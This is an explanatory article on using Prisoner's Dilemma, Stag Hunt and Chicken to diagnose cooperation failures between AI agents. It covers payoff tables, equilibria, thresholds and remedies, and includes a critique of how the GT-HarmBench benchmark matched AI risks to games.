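# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken as tests of cooperation among AI agents

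## The three games and how to read them

Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken are two-player games in which each player chooses between cooperating and looking after itself, without knowing the other's choice. Researchers have studied games of this kind since the 1950s, first with human players and later with computer programs. They now also use them to test whether two AI agents will cooperate, misjudge each other or fight. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with some freedom over how they do it.

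Suppose two companies each run an agent that downloads records from the same public database, which slows down for everybody when too many requests arrive. Each agent can send requests at a modest rate or as fast as possible, and must choose before seeing what the other is doing. The better choice depends on how the possible results compare. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, rushing is quicker whatever the other agent does, so the two tend to clog the database together. In a Stag Hunt, two modest users would both finish sooner than a lone rusher, so holding back is better, but only if the other agent holds back too. In Chicken, two rushers would crash the database and lose all their work, so an agent does best to rush when the other holds back and to hold back when the other rushes.

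### Three payoff tables

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists write problems like the one above as a table, in which one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column. Each player has two moves, cooperate (C) and defect (D), where C is the move that benefits both players if both choose it. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

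The same four letters stand for the payoffs in all three games. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff).

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | R, R | S, T |
| **D** | T, S | P, P |

The numbers in the next three tables match those that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind presented as the canonical examples in 2017. Their paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studies how programs that learn by trial and error come to cooperate or not.

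| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on a lesser charge. Silence is cooperation (C) and confession is defection (D), because the suspects are cooperating with each other and the prosecutor isn't a player.

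The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that was trying to put military strategy on a scientific footing. Early in 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to play as the theory predicted, but the colleagues did not. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name, but its earliest use in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

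| Stag Hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag Hunt comes from a few lines in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but a hunter who sees a hare run past will go after it. Brian Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that Rousseau left much open, including what a hare is worth next to a share of the stag and whether two hunters might both chase the hare. These gaps have to be filled to turn the story into a game. Waiting for the stag is C and chasing the hare is D, and a hunter who waits alone gets nothing.

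In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hare carries no risk. Skyrms also allows a variant in which a hare is worth more to a hunter who has no competition for it. The standard table uses this variant, giving 3 for chasing the hare alone and 1 when both chase it. Defecting is then safer than cooperating, because its worst result is 1 rather than 0, but it is not perfectly safe, because its payoff still depends on the other player.

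| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is named after a contest between drivers. Bertrand Russell's *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) describes two fast cars that start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. The driver who swerves first is treated with contempt. Russell was writing about "brinkmanship", the Cold War policy of pushing a nuclear confrontation close to war in the hope that the other side would back down. He argued that statesmen were staking hundreds of millions of lives in a game that people condemned when boys played it. Swerving is C and driving straight on is D. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove. A payoff of 0 understates how bad a head-on collision is, but finding the better response to a given move by the opponent requires only the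 order of the four payoffs, and the order is right because a crash is worse than the shame of swerving.

### Best responses and equilibria

A player's best response is the move that gives it the highest payoff against a particular move by the other player. Comparing the two rows within one column gives the row player's best response to that column. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for C and 4 for D. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for C and 1 for D. D is the best response in both cases. A move *dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so D dominates C for the row player. The same holds for the column player because the table is symmetric.

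The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach D by this argument. The player doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs or whether the other player is rational.

Neither Stag Hunt nor Chicken has a dominant move, so a player has to predict what the other will do. In Stag Hunt, the best response is to make the same move as the other player. Against a cooperator, C scores 4 and D scores 3, and against a defector, C scores 0 and D scores 1. In Chicken, the best response is to make the opposite move. Against a cooperator, D scores 4 and C scores 3, and against a defector, C scores 1 and D scores 0.

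A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. On a payoff table it is a cell where each move is a best response to the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one such cell, mutual defection: a player who switches from D to C there drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation fails the test, because a player who switches to D rises from 3 to 4. Stag Hunt has two equilibria, both players cooperating and both defecting. Chicken has two as well, the two cells in which one player swerves and the other does not. (Stag Hunt and Chicken each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities, known as a mixed-strategy equilibrium.)

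A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. But neither player can bring this about alone, and once both cooperate, each would gain by defecting. This seems to be why the game interested Flood and Dresher, who saw it as a counterexample to the claim that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

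In Stag Hunt, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection. It raises each player's payoff from 1 to 4 and, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is stable once the players reach it. In Chicken, every other outcome is a Pareto improvement on the crash, but there is no Pareto improvement on either equilibrium. Moving from 4 and 1 to 3 and 3 would be fairer and raise the total, but the player getting 4 would lose.

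### Greed and fear

Following earlier work, Leibo and colleagues call a two-move game a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions. The first three are R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The fourth is that players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 1 | 4 > 1 | 3 > 0 |
| R > S | 3 > 0 | 4 > 0 | 3 > 1 |
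| 2R > T + S | 6 > 4 | 8 > 3 | 6 > 5 |
| Greed (T > R) | yes, 4 > 3 | no, 3 < 4 | yes, 4 > 3 |
| Fear (P > S) | yes, 1 > 0 | yes, 1 > 0 | no, 0 < 1 |
| Best response to C | D | C | D |
| Best response to D | D | D | C |
| Equilibria in the table | both D | both C; both D | one C and one D, either way round |

R > P means that mutual cooperation is better for each player than mutual defection. R > S means that mutual cooperation is better for a player than being the only one to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, R > S follows from S being the lowest payoff. In Chicken it has to be a separate condition because S is above P, and without it a player could prefer yielding to a defector over cooperating with a cooperator.

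The third condition is that mutual cooperation gives each player more per round than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages half of T + S. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, alternating gives 2 a round and steady cooperation gives 3. In Chicken, alternating gives 2.5 against 3 for cooperation, and the two would be equal if T were 5 instead of 4. The other conditions depend only on how a player ranks the outcomes, but this one depends on the size of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers only sometimes include a version of it in the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

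Greed is the gain from defecting against a player who cooperates, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a player who defects. Both terms describe differences between payoffs, not emotions, so they apply even to a program with no feelings. In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) measure greed as T − R and fear as P − S. They divide each by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game so that games on different scales are comparable, a method they credit to earlier authors. In the standard tables, the Prisoner's Dilemma scores ¼ on both, Stag Hunt scores ¼ on fear and −¼ on greed, and Chicken scores −¼ on fear and ¼ on greed. Every positive score is ¼, so if players behave differently in Stag Hunt and Chicken, the reason is not a stronger incentive to defect in one of them.

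A fourth type of game, which Valencia-Romero and Grogan call harmony, has neither greed nor fear. With R=4, T=3, S=1 and P=0, for example, cooperating dominates defecting, so there is no dilemma.

Knowing which reason a game gives for defecting helps an observer interpret a defection. If a player that cares only about its own payoff defects in Stag Hunt, it must think the other player is fairly likely to defect, since cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. If it defects in Chicken, it must think the other player is fairly likely to cooperate. An observer can't infer its expectations from a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best response to either move.

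### Conflict and coordination failure

A log of moves shows mutual defection as D, D in all three games, though the players' incentives differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is the only equilibrium, and players who end up there may have predicted each other perfectly. In Stag Hunt it is one of two pure-strategy equilibria. Each player has made the best reply to the other's move, but both would prefer mutual cooperation. In Chicken it is not an equilibrium, because each player would have done better to swerve given the other's move.

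A coordination failure is a bad outcome that players reach even though their interests agree, because each misjudges what the other will do. Stag Hunt is a clear example, since both players rank mutual cooperation first and have nothing to bargain over. Skyrms writes that rational players can reach the better equilibrium but need "a measure of trust to do so", and he finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort. How much trust the players need depends on the exact payoffs. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant when its move has the higher expected payoff against a player who is equally likely to make either move. Coordination also fails when one hunter waits for the stag while the other chases the hare, and the hunter who waited gets 0.

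A conflict is a bad outcome that arises because the players' interests partly oppose each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's best result, a payoff of 4, leaves the other with 0. In Chicken, the drivers agree that a crash would be the worst result but disagree about who should swerve.

One way to tell whether a failure comes from conflicting interests or from uncertainty about the other player is to imagine that a player learns the other's move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this changes nothing, since the player defects either way. In Stag Hunt a hunter who knows that the other is waiting for the stag will wait too, and the failure disappears. In Chicken the crash also disappears, because a driver swerves if it knows that the other will go straight. But one driver still gets 4 and the other 1, and both now have a reason to commit first. A crash in Chicken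 requires a misjudgement, as the failure in Stag Hunt does, but the game still belongs with conflict because the drivers gamble on each other's nerve to win a prize that only one of them can have.

### Why researchers use games this small

In *2 × 2 games played once*, Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport say experimental games are popular because they are convenient, giving social scientists a well-defined task that subjects can understand within minutes. By the early 1970s, one bibliography of research with such games had about 1,000 entries.

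A more important advantage is that the experimenter sets the incentives in the payoff table and so knows them exactly. When two agents deployed by different companies get in each other's way, an investigator may have to guess what each stood to gain. In a game, the experimenter can work out in advance what a player that cares only about its own points would do, and compare this with what players actually do. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) takes this approach, reporting six experiments and analyses that compare the theory with how real people behaved in games and bargaining.

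The experimenter controls the points but not what the player cares about. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other player's points as much as its own, so it adds up the two numbers in each cell. Against a cooperator, the total is 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Against a defector, it is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. C now dominates D, so by its own preferences this player is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the table is the same. A high rate of cooperation may therefore mean either that the players found a way around the dilemma or that their preferences meant they never faced one.

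Small games are also quick to run. Each player makes one decision per play, and a program can make thousands in the time a person needs to read the instructions. People and programs can play from the same payoff table, so we can compare their choices directly.

Leibo and colleagues object that a payoff table treats cooperation as a single act, whereas real cooperation extends over time and comes in degrees, and each party sees only part of what the other is doing. They therefore built small simulated worlds in which programs moved around and gathered food, and derived payoff tables from the results.

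Research on these games uses three kinds of player. The first were people, who bring their own habits of trust and suspicion to the laboratory. The second are learning programs, which start with no knowledge of the game and adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they collect. The DeepMind programs were of this kind, and each treated the other player as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what the other might be learning. The third are language-model agents, which choose their moves by querying a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Such an agent usually gets the rules in words and answers with a move. Unlike a learning program, it does not start from nothing, because at least the best known of these games almost certainly appeared in the model's training text. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 found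 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the training text probably included many writings of this sort.

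## Choosing the game that matches the failure

Someone who has seen two agents fail, or worries that they might, usually has a description of events but no payoff table. They can find the right game without exact payoffs by asking two questions about each agent. Would it defect if it were sure the other would cooperate? Would it defect if it were sure the other would defect?

A yes to the first question is a sign of greed and a yes to the second is a sign of fear, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

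| Sure that the other cooperates | Sure that the other defects | Payoffs | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | defects | T > R, P > S | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| cooperates | defects | R > T, P > S | Stag Hunt |
| defects | cooperates | T > R, S > P | Chicken |
| cooperates | cooperates | R > T, S > P | Harmony (no dilemma) |

An evaluator should use an agent's payoffs to judge whether it gains by defecting when the other agent cooperates and when the other defects, because the agent may have defected by mistake. It also helps to check first that both agents would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. If they prefer mutual defection, and each gains by defecting whatever the other does, the game is Deadlock and there is no failure of cooperation to repair.

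### Three cases

Suppose two agents work for different teams and share a quota of 600 requests an hour to an outside service. Each can spread its requests over the hour (C) or send them as fast as possible (D). Rushing makes some requests fail, and failed requests still use up quota. If both agents spread their requests, each gets 300 answers. If one rushes, it gets 400 and the other gets 150, and 50 are lost. If both rush, each gets 250 and 100 are lost. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each agent gets 100 more answers by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both do better if neither rushes.

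A small change in the service's rules would turn the game into Chicken. If the service locked both accounts whenever both agents rushed, mutual defection would pay 0 instead of 250, so an agent that was sure the other would rush would hold back and take its 150. An investigator could receive the description "two agents competed for a quota" for either game.

In the second case, two agents send each other payment instructions. A safety check can catch forged instructions, but only if both agents run it, because one has to sign what the other verifies. Suppose the protection adds 4 to each agent's payoff and running the check subtracts 1. If both run it, each gets 3. An agent that runs it alone gets −1, and an agent that skips it gets 0 whatever the other does. Each agent therefore does best to run the check if the other will, and to skip it otherwise. This is a Stag Hunt in which skipping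 the check corresponds to hunting hare, which also has a fixed payoff in Skyrms's basic version.

The third case is a game of Chicken, in which two agents book deliveries at a warehouse with one loading bay. Both want the nine o'clock slot, and each can offer to share it (C) or insist on all of it (D). If both offer to share, each lorry gets half the slot. If only one insists, its lorry gets the whole slot and the other comes in the afternoon. If both insist, the booking system rejects both and neither delivers that day. An agent does best to insist if it is sure the other will share, and to offer to share, and so take the afternoon, if it is sure the other will insist.

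The delivery case shows why it also helps to compare R with S. If a lorry needs a whole slot to unload, the afternoon is better than half of the nine o'clock slot. The two questions get the same answers as before, but sharing now serves neither agent. One lorry should come in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and the agents disagree only about which goes first. Game theorists call this Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it.

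### Matching the remedy to the game

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for fear doesn't remove greed. Assurance, meaning good evidence that the other agent will cooperate, is enough to fix the failure in the safety check. It doesn't help with the quota, where an agent that is certain the other will hold back still gets 400 by rushing and 300 by holding back. At the loading bay it can do harm, because if each agent becomes sure that the other will share, both insist and neither delivers.

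Insurance against being exploited has a similar limit. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, raising S from 0 to 1.5 removes the fear, since cooperating against a defector now gives a higher payoff than defecting, but the greed remains and the game becomes Chicken. Lowering T from 4 to 2.5 removes the greed but not the fear, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt, where assurance would help. Subtracting 2 from a player's payoff for every defection, whatever the other player does, makes cooperating dominant in all three standard tables, because defecting never gains a player more than 1 in any of them.

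### The overused Prisoner's Dilemma

Social scientists have complained for decades that their colleagues call too many situations Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a 1967 article about how much a society should save, the economist Amartya Sen separated two problems that look alike. In his "isolation paradox", a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. In his assurance problem, each person would contribute if the others did. The isolation paradox requires somebody to enforce an agreement, while the assurance problem requires only that people be confident the others will contribute. Some writers still call the Stag Hunt the Assurance Game, a name that Skyrms traces to Sen.

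The same complaint arose about public goods, such as defence and social order, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor recalls that most writers assumed the problem of providing these goods was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that he set out to question whether that game described people's preferences correctly.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma in international relations. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis uses the Stag Hunt to show how states that all want to keep things as they are can still end up in an arms race. A hunter may suspect that another hunter doesn't understand the situation or can't resist a passing rabbit, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to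 defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma differs, he writes, in having "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect", or greed as well as fear.

One of his examples shows how easily an analyst can leave out the evidence needed to tell the games apart. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built. Russia building alone was by far the worst for Britain, so Britain had reason to build if it was sure that Russia would. But the memorandum left out the outcome in which neither built. Without it, a reader can't tell whether Britain would still have wanted the railway if it had been sure that Russia would not build, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or would have preferred that neither build, as in a Stag Hunt.

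Jervis seems to have made the mistake himself. He argues that guaranteeing a fair price for the property of white people who left Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, would make them more likely to stay. He assumes that all of them would stay if most of the others did, but that in a mass departure everyone would want to be among the first to go, because late leavers would get less. He calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, but by his own assumptions it is a Stag Hunt, because anyone sure that the others will stay also stays. The guarantee could therefore work by reducing the loss from leaving late, since there is no greed to overcome.

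Skyrms argues that even a true Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Stag Hunt if the players expect to meet again. He takes the point from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a character called the Foole thinks breaking a promise can be reasonable. Hobbes answers that the Foole has forgotten the future, since nobody will deal with him afterwards. If others cooperate only with those who have cooperated, cooperating becomes the best response to them, while defecting remains the best response to habitual defectors. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) likewise treats strategies that punish defectors as turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

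One of two replies to the complaint is that Skyrms's argument does not change the single encounter. Two agents that meet once and keep no record of each other are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the chance of meeting again changes their incentives. An investigator therefore has to settle whether the agents will meet again and could recognise each other before answering the two questions.

If the only aim is to prevent a bad outcome, there is a good argument for assuming a Prisoner's Dilemma when the game is unclear. A penalty strong enough to overcome both greed and fear also works on fear alone, whereas assurance fails if there is any greed. However, penalties cost money and need an enforcer, which agents from two different companies may not have. The argument is also a poor basis for choosing a test. A Prisoner's Dilemma can't show whether an agent would cooperate if it trusted its partner,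 because a selfish player would have no reason to cooperate even then.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. It says researchers need a better model of how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority. Neither game's standard payoff table includes a move for making or enforcing an agreement, so the objection applies equally to agents that can sign contracts.

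### When agents care about each other

The answers to the two questions also depend on how much an agent cares about the other's results. The previous section showed that a player who values both payoffs equally isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In most cases a player cares less than that about the other's payoff, and might add only a fraction of it to its own. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who adds half values mutual cooperation at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator at 4 + 0 = 4.

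| Share added | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| a quarter | 3.75 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| a third | 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | tie: both moves always pay the same |
| a half | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | Harmony: C dominates |

With the standard payoffs, a player loses its greed and its fear at the same point, when the weight it gives the other player's payoff reaches a third. The game therefore changes directly from a Prisoner's Dilemma to harmony. It never becomes a Stag Hunt, which would require the player to lose its greed but keep its fear.

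A considerate player weighs what it gains by defecting against what the other player loses. If it defects against a cooperator, it gains T − R and the other loses R − S, so greed disappears once the share of the other's payoff that it counts as its own is above (T − R)/(R − S). If it defects against a defector, it gains P − S and the other loses T − P, so fear disappears once that share is above (P − S)/(T − P). In the standard table, both fractions are 1/3.

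With other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a player who adds a share of the other's payoff to their own can end up in a different game. If P is 2 instead of 1, fear lasts until the share reaches 1, so a player who adds half has R=4.5, T=4, P=3 and S=2, which is a Stag Hunt. If P stays at 1 and T is 5 instead of 4, fear disappears at a share of one quarter and greed at two thirds, so the same player has T=5, R=4.5, S=2.5 and P=1.5, which is Chicken.

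Rivalry can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player in the standard Stag Hunt subtracts half the other's payoff from their own, their payoffs become T=3, R=2, P=0.5 and S=−1.5, which is the ordering of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents told to outperform each other could therefore fail at a task even when their owners' interests agree.

### How GT-HarmBench matched risks to games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) diagnosed situations on a much larger scale in *GT-HARMBENCH*. To test language models on dangerous situations that AI might create, they started with the 1,612 valid entries then in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read the category and description of each entry and decided whether the risk arose from several parties making choices that affected one another. It accepted 604 entries and excluded risks such as those caused by a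 technical fault in a single system.

GPT-5.1 then marked which of six games could fit each of the 604 risks. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes, Coordination (in which the players only have to make the same choice) and No Conflict (in which one choice is best for everybody). It marked an average of 3.01 games per risk, for a total of 1,816 risk-game pairs.

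GPT-5.1 wrote a scenario for every pair, with a first-person story of about 300 words for each side and a payoff table that the stories did not mention. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because the minister ranks speeding up alone as the best outcome, followed by both sides accepting limits, both speeding up, and accepting limits alone.

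Finally, GPT-5.1 scored each scenario out of 10 for realism and for how well it matched the intended game. The researchers kept those that scored at least 8 on both.

| Game | Scenarios kept | Scenarios removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 168 | 35% |
| Coordination | 180 | 78 | 30% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 9 | 24% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 8 | 5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 11 | 2% |
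| Chicken | 379 | 7 | 2% |
| All six games | 1,535 | 281 | 15% |

Among other checks, Cobben and colleagues used a program to compare the order of the payoffs in each scenario with the definition of its game, and 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios passed. This is good evidence that the payoffs are in the right order, but the models in the main experiment saw only the stories. About 39% of the Chicken scenarios also have a weakness that the program did not look for. In these scenarios, mutual cooperation doesn't give the players a higher total than one yielding to the other, which fails the condition 2R > T + S.

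To check the stories, two members of the research team each read 30 scenarios, five per game, without seeing the payoffs, and named the game. They agreed on 26, giving a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement while allowing for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). This compares the two readers with each other, not with the game GPT-5.1 had been writing each story to match, so they could have agreed on a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that had no part in writing the stories, named the intended game 97.3% of the time, which is some reassurance.

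These checks can show that a story describes the intended game, but not that the underlying risk has that structure. The average of three games per risk suggests that the repository entries rarely contain enough detail to identify a single game. GPT-5.1 matched 501 of the 604 risks with the Prisoner's Dilemma and 485 with the Stag Hunt, so at least 382 risks received both labels. Yet an agent sure of the other's cooperation would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate in the Stag Hunt.

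Cobben and colleagues conclude that real risks are often strategically ambiguous. Their instruction to GPT-5.1 to "be generous about game fit" probably added to the ambiguity. Short descriptions of risks also tend to cover what might go wrong but not what each party would gain, which is what distinguishes the games. In the autonomous weapons story, GPT-5.1 supplied the minister's ranking of outcomes. A minister who preferred mutual limits to a military advantage would be in a Stag Hunt, even with the same weapons and rival.

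The number of scenarios per game therefore doesn't show how common each game is outside the benchmark. Prisoner's Dilemmas outnumber Stag Hunts by 490 to 317 mainly because the filter removed a third of the Stag Hunts. It may have removed so many because it is hard to write a realistic story about a dangerous technology in which nobody is tempted to get ahead. The mix affects any overall score, because models behave differently in different games. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reached the best joint outcome in 18% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 85% of the Stag Hunts. Anyone using the benchmark to study a particular deployment would do better to answer the two questions for that deployment and look at the results for the matching game.

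### What symmetric two-player games leave out

All six games are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choice with the same ranking of outcomes. Cobben and colleagues defend this as a way to study the strategic problem separately from differences in power or information. They argue, for example, that a regulator and a firm differ in power but face the same underlying dilemma as players in a symmetric game.

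The example of a regulator and a firm is doubtful. Suppose inspections are costly, so the regulator wants to inspect only if the firm is cheating, and the firm wants to cheat only if the regulator isn't inspecting. Whatever moves they make, one side would want to change, so no pair of moves is an equilibrium. Each of the three standard games has at least one such pair.

Asking the two questions separately for each agent will reveal this kind of mismatch. In the quota case, the first agent might rush whatever the second did, while the second would rush only in response. The second agent has the preferences of a Stag Hunt player, but assurance can't help it because the first agent will defect. Giving both agents the same payoff table would hide the problem.

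Adding players can also change the outcome. Cobben and colleagues suggest that a two-player game can represent one pair within a larger group while the others' behaviour stays fixed. Skyrms cites David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people can't. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, hunting hare always yields 3, while hunting stag yields 4 if everyone does it and 0 otherwise. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will do so is above 75%. A hunter who is 90% sure of each companion, independently, should hunt stag with one companion (90%) or two (81%), but not with three (73%). Similarly, a safety check that two agents would both adopt could fail among four agents that trusted each other just as much.

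Real agents may also have more than one way to cooperate. Golman and Page modelled a population choosing among several kinds of stag and a safe hare, and found that adding more kinds of stag made it more likely that everyone would end up hunting hare. Two agents that both want a safety check still have to pick the same one, and a payoff table with a single cooperative move can't test whether they do.

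## Setting the payoffs

Choosing a game fixes the order of the four payoffs but not their sizes. The sizes determine how much a player must trust the other for cooperation to be the better choice in a Stag Hunt, and how often two drivers crash in Chicken. Two tests that use the same game can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

### How sure a player must be

Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. A move's expected payoff is the average of its two possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating yields 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3q. Defecting yields 4 with probability q and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q.

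| Standard table | Expected payoff of C | Expected payoff of D | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3q | 1 + 3q | D, always by exactly 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4q | 1 + 2q | C if q is above 1/2 |
| Chicken | 1 + 2q | 4q | D if q is above 1/2 |

In the Stag Hunt, a player should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The threshold is the same in Chicken, but a driver who thinks the other will probably swerve should go straight. These thresholds apply to a single meeting and change if the players expect to meet again.

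Changing the payoffs can change how confident an agent needs to be in its partner before cooperating, even when it remains the same type of game. In the safety check that two agents have to run together, an agent that skips the check gets 0. An agent that runs it gets 3 if its partner does too and −1 if not. If the partner runs it with probability q, the average payoff from running it is 4q − 1, so running it is better when q is above 1/4. If running the check took 3 points off the payoff instead of 1, the payoffs would be 1 and −3, the average would be 4q − 3, and the threshold would be 3/4. Both versions are Stag Hunts, but an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to run or skip the check should run it in the first version and skip it in the second.

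The threshold also affects how much distrust a defection reveals. A self-interested agent that skips the low-effort check must think its partner is less than 25% likely to run it, but it could skip the high-effort check even if it thought its partner was 70% likely to run it.

In any Stag Hunt, a player who cooperates gains R − T if the other cooperates and loses P − S if the other defects. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)). With the standard payoffs, the loss and the gain are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

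### Risk dominance

Suppose the evaluator raises P, the payoff when both players hunt hare, from 1 to 2 in the standard Stag Hunt. If q is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag still averages 4q, but hunting hare now averages 2 + q. Stag is therefore the better choice only when q is above 2/3, up from 1/2. Against a partner who is equally likely to make either move, stag averages 2 and hare 2.5, so mutual hare hunting has become the risk-dominant equilibrium. Both players would still prefer to hunt stag together, which gives each of them 4 instead of 2.

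In a Stag Hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one both players prefer. The game is easy when that equilibrium is also risk-dominant, as with the cheap safety check, and hard when the other one is. In the standard table, both moves average 2 at q = 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A small change to any payoff would make one of them risk-dominant.

### The cost of a crash

Two agents with no way of settling who yields may not reach either of Chicken's pure equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver chooses at random, which it will do only if swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always choose the better move. If the other driver swerves with probability q, the expected payoffs in the standard table are 1 + 2q for swerving and 4q for going straight. These are equal when q = 1/2, so both drivers go straight in 1/4 of games,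 and each driver's expected payoff is 2.

If a crash gives each driver −10 instead of 0, the expected payoff from going straight is 4q − 10(1 − q), or 14q − 10. Setting this equal to the expected payoff from swerving, 1 + 2q, gives q = 11/12. Each driver now goes straight only 1/12 of the time, so they crash in 1/144 of games. Each driver's expected payoff rises from 2 to about 2.83, even though the worst outcome is much worse.

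In Chicken, a driver who goes straight instead of swerving gains 1 if the other driver swerves (4 instead of 3) and loses 11 if the other goes straight (−10 instead of 1). The two moves therefore have equal expected payoffs only if the other driver swerves eleven times as often as it goes straight. If q is the probability that the other driver swerves, the expected payoff from swerving is 1 + 2q. This doesn't include the crash payoff, P, because a driver who swerves never crashes. A worse crash raises q in equilibrium, which raises the expected payoff from swerving. Both moves have the same expected payoff in equilibrium, so each driver's expected payoff rises too.

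This benefit depends on the drivers responding to the change. If both kept swerving only half the time, the average payoff would fall from 2 to −0.5. A tester can check for this response by running Chicken with two values of P and seeing whether the agents swerve more when the crash is worse. The number of crashes is a poorer measure, because at a crash rate of 1/144, a run of 100 games has about an even chance of containing none.

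### An index for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no threshold, so to a player who cares only about its own payoff the sizes don't matter. Researchers have still looked for a number that measures how severe the dilemma is. The best known is the K-index, which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

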